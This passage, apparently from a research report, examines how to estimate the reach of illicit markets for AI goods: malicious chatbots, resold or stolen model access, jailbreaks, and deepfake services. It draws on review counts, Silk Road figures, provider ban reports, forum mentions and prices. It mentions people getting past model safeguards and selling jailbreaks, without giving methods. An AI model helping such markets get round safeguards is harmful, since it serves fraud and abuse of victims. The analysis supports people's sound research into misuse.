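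Reviews are more useful for comparing sellers than for estimating total sales. A Delft University of Technology thesis that also used a seized database (Stinenbosch, 2019) found that public records explained much of the variation in sales and could identify the leading sellers. This is compatible with the large errors on Hansa, because undercounting every seller's sales by a factor of four would make the total wrong without changing the ranking.

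### From sales to people

Even a perfect record of sales doesn't show how many people made purchases. Silk Road is a useful example because there are two sets of official figures for it. The first comes from the criminal complaint against its operator, which PBS and International Business Times reported. International Business Times UK published the later set.

| Silk Road | Criminal complaint, 2013 | Later figures |
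|---|---|---|
| Registered users | 957,079 | Not given |
| Buyer accounts | 146,946 | 115,391 |
| Seller accounts | 3,877 | 3,748 |
| Transactions | 1,229,465 | 1.53 million |
| Value of sales | About $1.2 billion | $213.8 million |

Only about 15 per cent of registered users had bought anything, so counting registrations would have overstated the number of buyers more than sixfold. Counting transactions would have overstated it even more, because the average buyer account made eight purchases according to the first set of figures and 13 according to the second. The US Department of Justice said only that there were well over a hundred thousand buyers, which is consistent with both sets of figures.

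The number of accounts is also only a rough guide to the number of people, because some people open a second account after losing a password or to avoid attention, and others buy for their friends.

The two values of Silk Road's sales differ so much because of the exchange rate. In the complaint, prosecutors converted all the bitcoins at the rate at the time of filing, after the price had risen sharply. The later figure covers slightly more bitcoins but is less than a fifth as large, presumably because it is based on the rate at the time of each sale.

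If researchers count each review as one buyer, missing reviews lower their estimate and repeat purchases raise it. Suppose they find 10,000 reviews, which represent a quarter of all sales, and the average buyer makes ten purchases. There were then 40,000 sales but only 4,000 buyers. The estimate of 10,000 would be two and a half times the actual number of buyers, even though most sales had no review.

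### Why AI goods leave poorer records

This method works best when buyers pay for one item at a time and review it on the site where they bought it. Sales of AI goods often don't meet these conditions.

A subscriber to a hosted model may leave one review and pay monthly for a year. A count of reviews would miss 11 of the 12 payments but still count the customer correctly. Subscriptions therefore distort estimates of revenue more than estimates of the number of customers, although many subscribers leave no review and are not counted. Buyers of cheap digital goods also seem less likely than drug buyers to leave feedback, so a correction for missing reviews based on drug sales could be far too small. A customer who replaces a short-lived stolen account every month, however, makes 12 purchases a year and can look like 12 people.

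Resale causes larger errors. Suppose a thief privately sells 20 keys to a wholesaler, who supplies five resellers with 300 customers each. A researcher could count one deal, 20 keys or 1,500 customer accounts. If the average customer uses two of the resellers, the accounts belong to 750 people. If 2 per cent of them use the access to do harm, the trade reaches 15 harmful users, fewer than the number of keys. With different customers, that number could easily be several hundred.

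Some supply leaves no sales record. Regular partners make their deals in private messages, and people who find a free jailbreak or download an uncensored model don't buy anything. Download counts can't replace sales records because they include so many harmless users.

A listing with no feedback after several months has probably sold little if it is on a cryptomarket where most buyers leave reviews. Missing feedback is no evidence of low sales on a seller's own website or Telegram channel, because the seller controls the reviews there.

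### A bad estimate and what is wrong with it

The available studies make it easy to produce a large but worthless estimate of the number of buyers. Lin and colleagues counted 212 malicious AI services, and the service whose source code leaked in 2026 had about 200 paying users. Multiplying the two gives 42,400 buyers, a calculation that contains most of the mistakes a more careful estimate would have to avoid.

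To begin with, the figures come from different periods, because the researchers counted the 212 services in 2023, three years before the leak.

The biggest error is counting all 212 services as if they had paying customers, when 198 were free chatbots on public platforms. Multiplying only the 14 products for sale by 200 gives 2,800. The researchers obtained working copies of nine of those products, and counting only these would reduce the figure to 1,800.

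But the smaller figure could still underestimate the trade's reach, because it leaves out people who used the free chatbots.

The figure of 200 buyers is just as doubtful, because illicit sales are usually very uneven and one leaked service is weak evidence of the average. Soska and Christin found that about 70 per cent of sellers never sold more than $1,000 worth of goods, while the top 1 per cent accounted for 51.5 per cent of all sales. Suppose that one service in a hundred has 10,000 buyers and each of the others has 20. The average is then about 120, but a leak from a randomly chosen service would almost always show 20.

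Leaks aren't random either. A service with many customers probably attracts more hackers and journalists, though a carelessly run small one may be easier to break into. The estimate also depends heavily on which figure is used. WormGPT's known addresses received 84 payments in the summer of 2023, while a breach in 2026 exposed the details of roughly 19,000 users, not all of whom had necessarily paid. Applied to all 14 products, the payment figure gives 1,176 people and the breach figure gives 266,000.

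Adding up each service's customers also double-counts people who tried several services. Many buyers probably did so, because the products were often disappointing. If the average buyer tried three, 2,800 customer accounts would belong to about 930 people.

The 200 people who paid for the leaked service received only an ordinary model in disguise. Counting them all as dangerous, or assuming that none did any harm, would be a mistake.

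The calculation also leaves out downloaded models and resold access to ordinary models, which is probably a much larger trade. The figure of 42,400 could therefore be too high or too low, and is neither an upper nor a lower limit. The evidence supports only the claim that at least a few hundred accounts have paid for criminal chatbots. It is not enough to estimate a range for how many people used them to cause harm, because any range would depend mainly on guesses about the average number of buyers and what they did.

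### Bans and misuse reports

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google publish reports on misuse of their models and on the accounts they have closed. They can see requests, so their evidence is much closer to actual harm than a forum advertisement is. But Hughes and colleagues point out that the companies generally do not release the underlying data, so outsiders cannot check how they chose their cases or what they left out.

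The best-known cases may also be unusual. Hughes and colleagues cite an Anthropic report of cyber-espionage groups using coding assistants to run common hacking tools on a larger scale, and a rebuttal suggesting that many of these attempts failed. A state-backed group getting past a provider's safeguards is important, but it is little help in estimating how many ordinary fraudsters buy access from a reseller. An offender may also have opened an account in the normal way, without using the illicit trade.

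The number of closed accounts can be much larger or smaller than the number of people involved. Suppose a reseller has 300 customers and spreads their requests over 50 accounts, each of which is closed after a week and replaced. The provider would close 2,600 accounts in a year. If the reseller instead served everyone through ten accounts that lasted all year, the provider would close at most ten.

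A rise in bans is also hard to interpret. There may be more abuse, or the provider may have improved its detection or started closing accounts it would previously have only warned. If better detection drives offenders to uncensored models on their own computers, bans might rise at first and later fall even if the number of offenders stays the same.

Providers could get better figures by combining test purchases with their own records. A provider could buy credit from a reseller, send distinctive requests, and see which accounts they arrive through. If it found 40 accounts on one day and 50 on another, with 20 appearing both times, the biologists' method would give an estimate of about 100 accounts in total. This estimate could be too low if the reseller uses some accounts much more than others, or misleading if the reseller replaced many accounts between the two days. The provider would still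 have to estimate how many people shared each account, perhaps from differences in language, subject and working hours.

### Victims and forum mentions

Victims' reports are good evidence that thieves used somebody's access but a poor guide to the number of users. At official prices, a bill of $100,000 for one day could come from 10,000 people using $10 worth each or 100 people using $1,000 worth each. Some companies never notice the theft, and others keep quiet about it. When the access comes from free trials or shared subscriptions, the AI provider may be the only victim.

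The targets of AI-assisted crime are an even less useful source. Someone who receives a fraudulent email can rarely tell whether a model wrote it, and cannot know whether the sender used a stolen account, a free model or an ordinary subscription.

Forum mentions are easy to count, but they track attention more than use. In data Hughes and colleagues collected up to 2025, even WormGPT never appeared in as many as 25 threads at a time. Mentions of Claude rose quickly in early 2026, mainly because of ordinary programming.

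The software that sorts such discussions can miss many of them. Hughes and colleagues tested theirs on six sections of a forum known to be about AI, and it failed to assign 43.7 per cent of the threads to any topic. If the software misses a similar share every month, the counts can still show a trend. But it may be especially likely to miss new products and slang, so a count of topics could overlook a new trade just as it begins to grow.

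### Prices as a measure of safeguards

Hughes and colleagues suggest tracking the prices of some illicit services instead of trying to count their customers. Their example is a seller who, in the spring of 2023, offered to turn photographs of women into fake nude images for $1 each or $75 for 90. If safeguards make such images hard to produce, people without the necessary skill have a reason to pay for them, but the price should fall towards zero if anyone can make them with an ordinary chatbot.

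Researchers can see prices without knowing how many people buy. Prices can also be a better guide to harm than a count of sales. In early 2026, users of Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, could easily produce sexualised images of real people. A change like this could ruin the paid services even as the number of victims grows. Their low sales would then look reassuring, but a price near zero would be a sign that the images had become easy to get.

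Prices can also change for reasons other than safeguards. More sellers may enter the market, computing may become cheaper, interest may fade, or buyers' trust in sellers may change. Suppose buyers will pay $10 for a service when every seller is honest. If half the sellers become rippers, buyers who care about the average result will pay only $5, even though the safeguards are as strong as before. Better escrow could push the price back up to $10, and someone looking only at prices might mistake the rise for an improvement in safeguards.

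The product's quality must also stay the same. A jailbreak for a new model may cost more than one for an old model because the new model is more capable, even if its safeguards are weaker. Asking prices are unreliable when few people pay them, as the Hack Forums contracts showed.

Researchers could learn more by comparing the price of a forbidden image with the price of ordinary image editing from sellers with similar records, and repeating the comparison every few months. Changes in computing costs and general competition would affect both prices, so the gap between them would better measure the difficulty that safeguards add. Occasional test purchases could show whether the sellers delivered.

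Even a good price index would not measure how many people the trade reaches, because a high price could mean either that safeguards keep out nearly everyone or that many people are willing to pay. The index would mainly help show whether a particular kind of misuse is becoming easier for people who cannot get past the safeguards themselves. Hughes and colleagues propose such an index only for some kinds of safeguard and have not yet tested it.

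### How trust distorts the counts

The methods that buyers and sellers use to protect themselves also affect what researchers see. Whether an estimate is too high or too low depends on what the researcher counts, and the table lists the most likely mistake for each method.

| Trust device | Likely mistake | Effect on the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | Treating each review as one sale | Too low when many buyers leave no review; fake feedback pushes it up |
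| Established seller names | Treating each name as a different seller | Too high |
| Escrow | Assuming that a product still works because the buyer released the money | Too high |
| Sellers' deposits | Applying a fraud rate from a forum without deposits | Too low |
| Replacement guarantees | Treating each key or account as a different customer | Too high |
| Free samples | Counting only people who paid | Too low |
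| Vetting and private recommendations | Counting only public offers and trades | Too low |
| Vendor specialisation | Adding up sales at every step of the supply chain | Too high |

Counting seller names can greatly overstate the number of sellers. Soska and Christin found 29,258 combinations of seller name and market, which they reduced to 9,386 sellers by linking names that matched or shared an encryption key. Their method missed some connections, so the true number was probably lower. AI sellers who change brands often and do not use encryption keys would be harder to link.

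Specialisation among sellers can make estimates too high or too low. If a thief sells access to a wholesaler for $100, the wholesaler sells it to a reseller for $200, and customers pay the reseller $400, adding up the sales gives $700, though customers spent only $400. But someone who sees only the first sale would count one buyer and miss all the reseller's customers.

These errors do not necessarily cancel out. On a public cryptomarket, missing reviews may matter most and make the trade look too small, while replacement guarantees may make it look too large in a study of banned accounts. A researcher combining several sources would need to correct each one first, and the corrections for AI goods do not yet exist.

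### Why strong trust increases reach

Trust also affects how many people a working product reaches. Suppose 1,000 people want an unrestricted chatbot and one seller has a good one. On a forum full of scammers, perhaps 100 people would risk paying, and half of them would choose the real seller, so 50 would get the product. If a trusted middleman held the money and members quickly exposed cheats, 400 people might pay and 380 might get the product, more than seven times as many.

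Satisfied customers also renew their subscriptions and recommend the seller to others. The seller can then afford to find new jailbreaks or replace banned accounts, which keeps the product working for longer. Counting products would not capture the renewals, the referrals or how long each product lasts.

The number of public advertisements and complaints could fall even as the trade reaches more people. When buyers trust a few large sellers, there is less room for small ones, and regular customers may move to private channels. A forum with dozens of new brands and constant accusations of fraud may look more dangerous than one with a few trusted sellers, but supply fewer people. No study has followed an AI market closely enough to confirm this, though it fits the concentration of sales among large sellers in older markets.

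The effect should be strongest for resold access, where customers pay in advance and depend on the seller every day, and weakest for uncensored models that people can download for free and test themselves.

However, the number of customers who do harm with their access may grow more slowly than the total number of customers, because a reliable reseller also attracts cautious people who only want a cheaper subscription. Suppose a distrusted reseller has 50 customers and 20 per cent of them do harm. After building a good reputation, it has 380 customers, but only 5 per cent do harm. The number of customers has grown more than sevenfold, while the number who do harm has risen from 10 to 19.
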